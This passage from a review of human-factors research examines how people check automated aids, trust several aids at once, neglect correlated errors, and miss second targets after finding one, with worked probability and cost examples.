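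Looking without noticing is the most surprising of these routes, but the evidence for it depends on four people's memories. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may not have taken in the number, or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. The viewing times in the first experiment favour the former explanation, because people usually pause when they notice a contradiction.

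The mix of reasons people miss errors also varies between studies. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. They also describe an experiment in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The pilots may have noticed the contradiction and discounted it, or they may not have noticed it.

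These experiments are only indirect evidence, because the diagnosis was wrong but the readings were correct. They still suggest who would be harmed if the readings were wrong too. If every reading in the first experiment had agreed with the wrong diagnosis, the 18 students who accepted it would have done no worse, because the correct readings hadn't helped them. The 24 who caught the error would have lost the evidence they used, so the detection rate could have fallen by as much as 57 percentage points (24 of 42 students). Encouraging people to check more is therefore less useful if the information they check against is likely to be wrong at the same time.

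### What makes people use a voluntary check

The checks in the life-support simulation were reliable but voluntary, and students did less of the checking when it took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to try a control action. Most of the drop from 93.1% to 91.1% came from students whose aid carried out repairs for them. These students usually looked at the readings but skipped the control actions. All these figures come from faults that the aid had diagnosed correctly, so skipping steps had no bad consequences at the time.

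Timing may also affect how much people check. In the first experiment, students could confirm a diagnosis whenever they liked. Those with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, against about 28 seconds for those with the other two versions, even though all three gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, in which the aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the person vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one. A forced wait may therefore encourage checking, because people gain nothing by confirming early, but strong practice effects in that study make this uncertain.

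Seeing the aid fail once made a larger difference. In the second experiment, half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these 44 students, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Before the final failure, the students who had seen an early one also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%). The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no reliable difference.

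Students who had seen a failure differed much less from those who hadn't in how much they checked than in how many errors they made. They may read the numbers more attentively as well as open more of them, although the comparison is rough because there were only 11 errors in total. People also learn from an early failure of the diagnostic aid to distrust that aid in particular, but they don't learn that the tank readings could be wrong. Whether distrust spreads from one aid to others is a separate question.

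### Backup instruments that people do not switch to

A backup instrument only helps if people switch to it when the first one fails. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, tested whether people do this in a simulated juice factory. Participants poured liquid from two tanks into a mixing tank, trying to produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixture. The screen showed each tank's temperature twice, as a colour from blue to red and on a gauge.

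The 181 psychology students practised with either the colours or the gauges while the other display was hidden. The researchers then told them that the second display carried the same information and that they should switch to it if they had trouble with the first. Each student played three rounds with both displays visible. In most groups, one display failed halfway through each round and showed both supply tanks as cool whatever their real temperature, while the other stayed correct. The table gives the share of students who finished each round without overheating the mixture.

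| Trained on | Display that failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |

Students did about as well as those who had no failure when the display they had not trained on failed. When the display they had trained on failed, most overheated the mixture in the first round. They improved with each round, and by the third the difference from the no-failure group was no longer statistically significant for students trained on gauges. Students trained on colours were still far behind, even though the failure had happened at about the same point every time.

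Students had two signs that something was wrong. The colours and gauges disagreed about the supply tanks, and the mixture got hotter when students added liquid that the failed display showed as cool. The second sign was more useful because it also showed which display was wrong. Youmans and Ohlsson conclude that the students responded to the failure by changing how they decided what to pour, when they should have moved their attention to the other display.

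Some of the effect may simply be due to lack of practice with the display the students needed to switch to. They had never practised with it, so those who switched might still have used it badly. The success rates also don't show how many students noticed the fault, because a student could notice it and still overheat the mixture, or miss it and succeed by pouring cautiously.

The failed display misreported two tanks at once, so the errors had a common cause. But no group had just one misreported tank, so the experiment can't show whether the second error made detection harder or easier. It is only indirect evidence on the main question, though it shows that a correct backup may do little good if people have learned to work without it.

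### When agreement misleads

If an indication and its cross-check are both wrong, they may still agree, and people usually take agreement as a reason for confidence. Agreement justifies less confidence when both sources could have gone wrong for the same reason.

Take the hypothetical plant with three gauges on one tank. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the tank is too full, and that each gauge simply shows "normal" or "too full". A gauge shows "normal" 95% of the time when the tank is fine and 10% of the time when it is too full. If one gauge shows "normal", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the tank is nevertheless too full:

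(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026,

or about 1 in 39. If three independent gauges all show "normal", the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1³) / (0.2 × 0.1³ + 0.8 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. But if all three gauges take their reading from one sensor, the second and third add nothing and the chance is still 1 in 39. An operator who treats them as independent will underestimate the danger by a factor of almost 90.

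With a beta-factor of 10% for the false "normal" readings, the chance is about 1 in 320, still more than ten times the chance with fully independent gauges.

*Correlation neglect* means treating sources that share a cause as though they were independent. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Their participants earned money for estimating an unknown number from several computer-generated messages. In one condition the messages were independent. In the other, participants saw one computer's estimate directly, and each remaining message was the average of that estimate and a new one.

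Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the first computer's estimate is 200 and three others each estimate 100. The participant sees 200 and then three averages of 150. Someone who simply averages the four messages gets 162.5. The estimate of 200 has then counted once by itself and again in each of the three averages, which gives it 62.5% of the total weight when it should have 25%. Someone who works backwards from the averages recovers the three estimates of 100 and gets 125. (This leaves out anything that the person knew about the number beforehand.)

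Many participants in the experiment counted the shared estimate repeatedly in roughly this way, though others handled it well. Most had the arithmetic skills to avoid the mistake. Those who made it had trouble recognising the overlap and thinking it through, and they did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the underlying independent estimates.

No published experiment seems to test correlation neglect with automated aids that can fail. Enke and Zimmermann told participants exactly how the messages overlapped. Operators often have no such description and may not know that two displays draw on one sensor, or that two AI models are prone to the same mistakes, which could make the neglect worse. But an engineer who knows the plant might think of a shared power supply much more readily than a student thinks of double counting in an abstract puzzle.

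The air traffic control experiment can't show whether people neglect shared causes in automated aids. Participants who saw neither aid react may have taken this as two separate reassurances, or they may not have looked at an uncoloured pair of aircraft. A test would need two groups who see identical wrong indications, where one group knows that both aids rely on the same radar feed and the other knows that each has its own. If the first group checked the map no more often than the second, that would be good evidence of neglect.

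## Does one unreliable aid change how people treat the others?

In laboratory tasks where the aids look alike and do the same job, one unreliable aid usually changes how people treat the others. An operator who finds that gauge A is wrong has to decide whether to trust gauges B and C. She is right to doubt all three if one fault has corrupted them, but if only A is broken, doubting the others wastes her time and may lead her to ignore two good instruments.

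### Two hypotheses

*Component-specific trust* means judging each aid on its own record. *System-wide trust* means judging several separate aids as one unit with one reliability.

Suppose aid A is right 70% of the time and aid B is always right. With component-specific trust, a person learns to check A often and B hardly at all. With purely system-wide trust, she treats both aids as 85% reliable, their average, so she checks B too much and A too little. Checking A too little harms error detection more, because A makes all the errors.

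Experimenters test this by pairing a perfect aid with either a faulty aid or another perfect one, then comparing how people treat the first aid in each case. A common measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of an aid's recommendations that a person accepts. If people agree less with the perfect aid when the other aid is faulty, distrust has spread, which researchers call *contagion*.

The two hypotheses are defined in a way that favors system-wide trust. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) point out in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that any loss of trust that spreads from one component to another counts as system-wide trust, so trust is component-specific only if none spreads. They describe an experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw that gave people feedback on the performance of every component. People no longer trusted all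 the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. That result counts as system-wide trust, although these people were clearly telling the components apart.

### Gauges with good and bad aids

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could follow or ignore. The aids differed in reliability, at 100%, 85% or 75% depending on the condition. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall impression instead of evaluating each independently, as the system-wide hypothesis predicts.

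With only two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so some generalising is understandable. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also dropped the tracking task, in case people had treated the aids as one only because they were too busy to judge them separately, and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. Distrust of the faulty aid still spread to the others.

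People might also trust or distrust all the aids together, a pattern called system-wide trust, because they don't know how reliable each one is. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) tested this with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but agreement rates still showed largely system-wide trust. Not knowing how reliable each aid is can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

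In 2013, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) describes the same design, in which the first of the eight aids was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms had the larger effect. This pattern held for both *compliance*, which means acting when an aid signals a problem, and *reliance*, which means assuming all is well when it doesn't.

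These results suggest that people aren't simply averaging. One 70% aid among eight gives an average reliability of

(0.7 + 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 0.96,

or 96%, which is hard to distinguish from perfect. With two gauges, the average would be 85%. If people had been averaging accurately, contagion should have nearly vanished with eight gauges. They may instead be reacting to the fact that the system contains a bad aid at all.

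False alarms may spread more distrust to other aids than misses do, because people notice them more easily. A false alarm sends someone to check a gauge that turns out to be fine, but a miss that nobody notices can't damage trust. A gauge that wrongly shows a normal level is a miss, so although the operator has good reason to doubt the neighbouring gauges, she is less likely to do so than after a false alarm.

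Lopez and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people who distrust a whole system respond more slowly, perform worse and check more, even when the component they are using is reliable. In a flight simulation they cite, by Bean, Rice and Keller, system-wide trust made people worse at the tasks supported by every component, whether or not it was reliable.

### Distrust without any track record

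In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) tested whether losing trust in one device lowers trust in others among people who had only read about a failure. They asked 94 people online to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 to +3. A second study asked 120 people about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full.

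Rice and colleagues report that distrust of the failed device spread to the other devices in both studies. The statistical tests support this less clearly, because the overall comparison includes the failed device along with the four others. A significant interaction shows that trust fell by different amounts for different devices.

Of about a dozen personal characteristics tested, only how negatively people feel when automated devices fail predicted the loss of trust in the other devices. Age, income, education and familiarity with automation did not predict it. Negative feelings about failures accounted for 21% of the variation in the first study and 18% in the second. This is a modest finding, since people who say that failing devices upset them are nearly saying that they will lose trust after a failure.

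These participants may not have been making a mistake, either. A passenger knows nothing about the flaps, and a fault in the masks is some evidence that the airline maintains its aircraft badly. In the gauge experiments, though, people could see that the other aids were working.

### Three displays with different error rates

The gauge experiments mostly measured how much people depended on the aids, but Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, measured whether people caught the errors. Their 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

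Participants' detection rate for automation failures stayed mostly the same whatever the display's reliability, and they divided their gaze roughly equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures under high workload.

Foroughi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people trust the system as a whole by default. The similar detection rate across all three displays is the more telling evidence. People who judged each display separately would have expected few errors from the 95% display and so should have missed more of them. They did not, which suggests that they applied much the same standard to each display. However, they may have done so because they never worked out which display was worst, rather than because they knew and still treated the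 displays alike.

Looking equally at unequal displays can waste a lot of effort. Suppose each display produces 100 outputs, so that the three contain 30, 15 and 5 errors, and that a person has time to check 150 of the 300 outputs. If every check reveals any error present, the two strategies compare as follows:

| Outputs checked (70%, 85% and 95% displays) | Errors found, on average | Share of all 50 errors |
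|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 and 50 | 15 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 25 | 50% |
| 100, 50 and 0 | 30 + 7.5 + 0 = 37.5 | 75% |

A person using the uneven strategy finds 50% more errors but doesn't watch the best display, so they won't see a new fault there. Equal attention is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who suspects that the displays' reliability could change.

Misses remain harder to catch than false alarms when the automation almost never fails. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors in that time, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

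### When distrust stays with the faulty aid

The oldest experiments found the opposite pattern. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and they could control each one by hand or leave it to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action. Lopez and colleagues report that people's trust in that subsystem changed independently of their trust in the other two.

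Lopez and colleagues tried to produce component-specific trust. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with a different name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lights responded correctly only 60% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms still worked every time. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

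| | One voice, before → after | Four voices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: living room | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Trust: other three rooms (average) | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |
| Use: living room | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Use: other three rooms (average) | 34% → 51% | 36% → 35% |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living room, and the small changes elsewhere were not statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by almost 20 points. Lopez and colleagues classify this as system-wide trust because a fault in one component coincided with changes in all the others. The same term would also cover the gauge experiments, where distrust spread from one gauge to others, but the two effects change checking in opposite ways. An operator who distrusts gauge B because gauge A failed will check B more, while one who thinks better of B by comparison with A will check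 it less, which is dangerous if the same fault has corrupted both.

The rise may also have been unrelated to the living room. Students began with ratings near 50 for automation that had never failed, so those with one voice may have been learning how good the automation in the other rooms was. But that would not easily explain why students with four voices showed no similar rise over the same 48 trials.

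The number of voices had no statistically reliable effect on how much students used the automation, although the averages in the table look quite different. With 41 students in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also provides little evidence about detection, because the assistant announced each of its own failures.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people work with two agents on a simulated search-and-rescue task. Participants believed the agents were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each agent's actual reliability, but the other agent's reliability also biased them. The size and even the direction of that bias depended on which kind of agents they thought they had.

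### What may decide between the patterns

People seem more likely to judge aids separately when the aids do different jobs, but a difference in appearance alone may not be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which people worked with four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread among them just as it did among four similar-looking drones, perhaps because people still saw them all as drones. In Atchley's *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (2023), participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in both appearance and function. When one became less reliable, trust fell for that task only. However, coding problems in another of the three tasks compromised the findings, so this experiment is weak evidence.

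Robot swarms are at the other extreme because their many members work as one group. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports that as degradation increased, people thought less of a swarm's ability to find targets and explore terrain. The paper recommends showing people the swarm's state clearly enough that they don't abandon a working swarm or trust one that isn't working.

How long people use a system and how free they are not to depend on it may also matter. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies that ran over several days, including Lee and Moray's two, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most of the others gave novices less than an hour with the system. Many also imposed time pressure, a difficult main task or a second task, which leaves people little capacity to track each aid separately and little choice but to depend on the automation.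 The smart-home students had one easy task and no time limit.

No experiment has properly separated these explanations. The pasteurisation studies differ from most of the gauge experiments in length of exposure, type of task and how people could use the automation, and any of these could account for the different result. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024) reviews inconsistent findings about trust, including those on contagion, and lists 17 unresolved research questions. The operator of the hypothetical plant is busy and her gauges are alike, which favours system-wide trust, but she may have worked with them for years, which favours trusting each gauge separately.

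### When general doubt pays

These experiments provide indirect evidence about simultaneous errors, because most of them vary how often an aid is wrong over many trials. When one aid is 70% reliable and the other seven are perfect, only one indication is wrong at a time. Errors could coincide by chance on the three Navy displays, but the researchers were studying the effect of reliability, not of coincidence. The 2025 air traffic control experiment made two aids fail together, but only once, so participants had no earlier failure to teach them distrust. None of these experiments shows whether people who have learned to distrust one aid do better when a common cause corrupts all the aids.

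A calculation can at least show when they should. Suppose the plant has eight tanks with one gauge each, and the operator has just found that gauge A is wrong. Checking another gauge means a ten-minute walk to its tank. Either A alone is faulty or a failed power supply has corrupted all eight gauges. She can respond in three ways:

| What she does | If only A is wrong | If all eight are wrong |
|---|---|---|
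| Doubts only A | No walking, nothing missed | No walking, seven errors missed |
| Doubts every gauge | 70 minutes, nothing found | 70 minutes, seven errors found |
| Checks B, and continues only if B is wrong | 10 minutes, nothing found | 70 minutes, seven errors found |

With a beta-factor of 10%, there is a 10% chance that A's failure came from the shared cause. Suppose also that every missed error leads to an overflow that takes 300 minutes to clean up. Doubting only A then leads to an average of 0.1 × 7 × 300 = 210 minutes of cleanup. Doubting every gauge takes 70 minutes, so it is the better choice even though it will be a waste of time nine times out of ten. If the beta-factor were 1%, doubting only A would lead to an average of 21 minutes of cleanup, less than the 70 minutes that doubting every gauge would still take.

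Checking B first is better than trusting or distrusting all the aids, because B's reading shows whether the fault is shared. At a beta-factor of 10%, this takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16 minutes on average. General distrust alone lowers the operator's criterion for reporting an error but doesn't raise her sensitivity (d').

Checking one more gauge works this well only if the shared fault affects every gauge. If the failed supply feeds A, C and D but not B, the operator will find B correct and stop too soon. She needs to know which gauges share a supply so that she can check one of those. Rice and colleagues similarly recommend training pilots to know which automated systems depend on each other, since pilots are unlikely to stop feeling negative about a device that fails.

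## Does finding one error make people miss the next?

When people find one target in an image, they become more likely to miss a second, though common scoring methods exaggerate the effect. Radiologists described the problem in the 1960s, after colleagues who had spotted one abnormality on an X-ray overlooked another. They called it *satisfaction of search* because they thought the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. Psychologists mostly call it a *subsequent search miss*, because that name doesn't imply a cause.

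Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review more than 50 years of research on this question. They report that missing a further abnormality after finding one accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology. The effect also appears in simulated baggage screening and driving, and among students looking for the letter T among Ls. Within radiology, it occurs in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and bones. The students' results suggest that the effect comes from how people search in general.

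The targets in all these studies are objects in an image, such as tumours, weapons or letters, rather than wrong readings or wrong advice from an automated system, so the evidence is indirect. Someone who looks at the right spot can in principle see a tumour, but a gauge stuck at 60% looks just like a working one. The effect also differs from *cognitive lock-up*, in which people stay focused on a first fault and neglect later ones.

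### How large the effect is

Two recent studies used the three-version design, in which the same image appears with both targets or with only one of them. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Some faces stood out and others blended into the leaves. Sixty people with no medical training each searched 60 scenes, each with zero, one or two faces. They clicked on every face they found, said whether it was happy or angry, and clicked a cross when finished. Eighteen radiologists at a congress did a shorter version.

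In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested 34 residents, fellows and radiologists with breast-imaging experience and 42 students on 52 computer-generated breast images. Fifteen images contained two lesions, 30 contained one and seven contained none. Each lesion was either a mass or a calcification (a small calcium deposit).

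The table gives detection rates per target. The forest figures are for the hard-to-see faces, and the last row is for the lesions that people had not found first.

| Searchers and task | Found when alone | Found when there was another target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, forest scenes | 58.3% | 48.1% | 10 points |
| Radiologists, forest scenes | 68.5% | 50.0% | 19 points |
| Both groups, virtual mammograms | 52.2% | 29.6% | 23 points |

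The radiologists' drop in the forest task looks larger than the lay people's, but the 95% intervals overlap (about 5 to 32 points for radiologists and 4 to 16 for lay people), so the two groups may not differ.

The mammogram figure may be too high. Participants knew that no image held more than two lesions, and both groups often clicked on spots with no lesion. Someone searching an image with one lesion could therefore plausibly click twice to find it, while someone who had already found one of two lesions had only one click left for the other. This mattered little in the forest task, where false alarms were rare. The virtual mammograms also may not have tested the radiologists' training, because experienced searchers were faster than students but found no more lesions.

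The scoring method makes a large difference to the measured effect, because people tend to find the easier target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, used as their baseline the result the usual calculation would give if finding one target had no effect on finding the other. Against that baseline, a modest effect in two of their own data sets shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a third data set, published by other researchers, the effect survived but fell from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations. With the same kind of correction, the lay people in the forest task found 46.2% of hard faces after an easy one, against an expected 55.4%. The effect is therefore probably real, but some of the smaller effects reported in older studies may not be.

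A drop in hits can also reflect either lower sensitivity or greater reluctance to report abnormalities. According to Adamo and colleagues' review, radiologists in early studies of chest X-rays on film were less likely to find an abnormality when there was a second one, but they raised just as many false alarms, which points to lower sensitivity. In later studies of digital X-rays, false alarms fell too, so the second abnormality had made radiologists more reluctant to report anything. Nobody has explained why the results changed. Most laboratory studies count only hits, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

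### Do people stop looking too soon?

The oldest explanation, *satisfaction*, is that people stop searching early once they have found something. Researchers first tested it about 30 years after proposing it, and the results seemed to contradict it. Radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more of the second abnormalities. In a later study with a 30-second limit, radiologists did spend less time on images with two abnormalities, but they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, which makes the result hard to interpret.

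However, Hollingworth and colleagues point out that total time is a poor measure because it includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target, which can hide a shorter search for the second. They describe a study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. Adding an obvious nodule did not reliably change the total reading time, but readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others.

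In the forest task, excluding reporting time, people searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they missed a hard face that was alone in the scene. When they found the easy face and missed the hard one, they searched for 12.8 seconds. People who tended to stop soon after a first find also showed a larger effect, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.32, about 10% of the variation between people).

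Stopping early can be sensible. Of the 36 forest scenes with an easy face, 12 also had a hard one, so once a person had found the easy face, there was a one-in-three chance that the scene contained another. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, half had a hard one. A person who had learned these proportions during the task therefore had more reason to keep looking after finding nothing than after finding an easy face.

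*Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea earlier with the same kind of task, showing some groups scenes with two faces more often than others. The effect was larger when such scenes were rare. In another experiment, which Adamo and colleagues review, Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked people who had just found a target whether they expected a second. Those who tended to expect one searched for longer.

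In these experiments, people who found one target usually had nothing else to find. When errors have a common cause, such as a power supply shared by two gauges, an operator who knows about it would expect a second error after the first. A drop in detection caused by low expectations might then shrink or even reverse.

### Looked at but not recognised

If people missed targets only because they stopped searching too early, they would mainly miss targets they had never looked at. Researchers can test this with eye trackers by dividing misses into *search errors*, where the person never looks at the target, *recognition errors*, where they look too briefly to recognise it, and *decision errors*, where they look for long enough but reject it.

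In one study in Adamo and colleagues' review, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, and recognition errors were 20% more common when the image contained more than one abnormality. In simpler searches for letters, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear but find them hard to tell from normal tissue. In a letter search, a target such as a T is easy to recognise but could be anywhere on the screen.

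The boundaries between these categories are unreliable. Researchers usually separate recognition from decision errors with one cut-off for viewing time, though some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The boundary between search and recognition errors has a similar problem. *Errors in visual search* points out that looking two degrees to one side of a letter may be close enough to identify a bold T but not a faint one.

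One group of researchers had radiologists talk while they read chest X-rays, rather than relying on viewing time to classify misses. Fewer of the misses then counted as decision errors, which suggests that the radiologists had never noticed most of the second abnormalities they missed as possible problems. Some students in the life-support experiment may have overlooked contradictory readings in the same way.

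Recognition errors don't rule out early stopping, because a person who searches for longer may look at the same spot again and recognise the target the second time. Search errors don't prove early stopping either. Henderson, Birch-Hurst and Clark (2026), in *From Detection to Disruption*, recorded the eye movements of 178 adults searching for two targets. People began by surveying the whole scene but did not do so again after finding the first target. The researchers think that finding the first target biased where people looked next. If so, someone could search for a long time without ever looking at the second target.

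### Looking for more of the same

The *perceptual set* explanation is that finding one target prepares people to see similar ones and makes them worse at noticing different ones. An inspector who has just found a cracked weld might go on looking for cracks and overlook a missing bolt.

The best support for the idea that similarity between targets matters comes from a simulated baggage-screening task with close to 100 kinds of target. According to Adamo and colleagues' review, people missed fewer second targets when the two targets had the same colour or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the two were identical. But finding the first target still made people miss some identical second ones, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

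The mammogram study gives a more complicated picture. After finding one lesion, participants found the following shares of second lesions, and took the following times to get from the first lesion to the second when they found both:

| | Same kind of lesion | Different kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Students: found | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Experienced searchers: found | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Students: time between finds | 5.8 s | 10.8 s |
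| Experienced searchers: time between finds | 3.9 s | 5.7 s |

After finding one lesion, students were about half as likely to find a second if it was of a different kind than if it was of the same kind. Experienced searchers found both equally often but still took longer to find the different kind. Adamo and colleagues suggest that experienced searchers know masses and calcifications can occur together, and switch sooner from looking for one to looking for the other.

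Only five images contained one lesion of each kind, so the comparison depends on a small sample. Both groups saw the same images, though, so odd images alone would not easily explain why only the students found fewer lesions in these five. Lesions of the same kind were also exact copies of each other, unlike real tumours.

The bias may fade quickly. In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, people looking for letters were more likely to miss a second target that differed from the first in shape and rotation, but mainly when the search lasted a second or less. The bias might therefore affect reviewers who work for minutes at a time less than the letter experiments suggest.

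### What the first find uses up

The third explanation, *resource depletion*, is that the first target takes up attention and memory needed to find the second. Some of the evidence comes from the *attentional blink*, in which people fail to notice a second item that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they have just detected. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links this lapse to searches of still images, where people control the timing by moving their eyes. Those who looked at a second target within that window were more likely to miss it.

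In an experiment in Adamo and colleagues' review, surrounding a target with other items made people less likely to detect it, but only if they had already found another target. This fits the idea that a harder recognition task needs attention that is still occupied by the first target.

The evidence on memory is weaker. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first vanished once they had clicked on it, and concluded that it no longer occupied their memory. But people may also have missed fewer because a vanished target can't draw the eyes back. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) tested memory more directly by having people remember colours or shapes while they searched. In three experiments, the extra load had no effect on finding the second target. When the memory task and the search used the same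 feature, people did worse on the memory task. They may have put the search first, so these results don't rule out memory depletion, but they do count against the simple version of it.

To combine the three explanations, Adamo and colleagues suggest that the first target becomes an *attentional template*, a mental picture of what to look for. Holding the template uses up resources and favours similar targets, but the template fades with time, which would explain why people who search for longer miss less. The mammogram study supports this theory for students but only partly for experienced searchers. The theory also gives early stopping little independent role, but the forest results suggest that it does matter, at least when a search is long and difficult and people can't be sure they have seen everything.

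### Looking for several kinds of error at once

Having to look for several kinds of error can make people miss more, even before they have found one. *Detectability of Multiple Flaws* (1979) reports two experiments in which inspectors looked for each flaw in a separate session or for several flaws mixed together. In the first experiment, the flaws were of one type but differed in size, and mixing them did not change sensitivity (d') for any of them. In the second, the flaws were of different types, and d' was lower for every flaw in the mixed condition. The average criterion did not change in either experiment, so the inspectors had not just become more cautious.

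A calculation shows why this can happen even to an inspector with unlimited attention. Suppose that she looks for one type of flaw with a d' of 2 and wrongly rejects 5% of good items. From the formula for d', her hit rate is 64%. Now suppose that she has to look for three types. Each gives her a separate chance of mistaking a harmless mark for a flaw, so with the same standards she would reject

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

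or 14% of good items. To get back to 5%, she has to demand more evidence for every type, accepting only about 1.7% false alarms on each. She then recognises a given flaw 45% of the time and rejects 47% of the items that have one, because she sometimes rejects them for an imaginary flaw of another type. Her overall d' falls from 2 to about 1.6, though she is as good as ever at judging any single type.

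Flaws that differ only in size don't have this effect, because the inspector watches for the same kind of mark whatever its size. So the calculation fits both experiments, though limited attention could have added to the loss in the second.

In *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, people searching among four items answered correctly 90% of the time when looking for one particular target and 81% of the time when looking for two possible targets. With 16 items, the figures were 78% and 67%. Looking for two targets instead of one lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points in both cases.

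Researchers need to separate the effect of looking for several kinds of error at once from the effect of having already found one, because the remedies differ. A reviewer who becomes less sensitive when looking for several kinds could make a separate pass for each. That wouldn't necessarily help a reviewer who stops each pass after finding the first error.

### What reduces second misses

According to Adamo and colleagues' review, neither a written checklist nor a later one spoken aloud appears to have reduced how often radiologists missed a second abnormality after finding the first, although checklists can help people look for a single target. Radiologists who talked freely while reading images did miss fewer. Describing what they saw may have made them more deliberate than working through a list did, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

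Tools that make abnormalities stand out have had mixed results too. In one study, software that marks suspicious areas did not change how often radiologists missed a second abnormality, though according to the review, a later study had a different result. Injecting a dye that brightens some areas of an abdominal X-ray made these misses more common, possibly because radiologists paid less attention to areas without dye. The air traffic controllers who had only a highlighter may have missed uncoloured aircraft for a similar reason.

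Better images help people find more abnormalities but don't remove the effect. Rakusen, Eich and Adamo (2025), in *Dig a Little Deeper*, compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which lets the reader scroll through the breast in layers. Novices searching simulated images found more masses with tomosynthesis, including more second masses, but finding one mass reduced their detection of a second by about as much as it did with ordinary mammograms.

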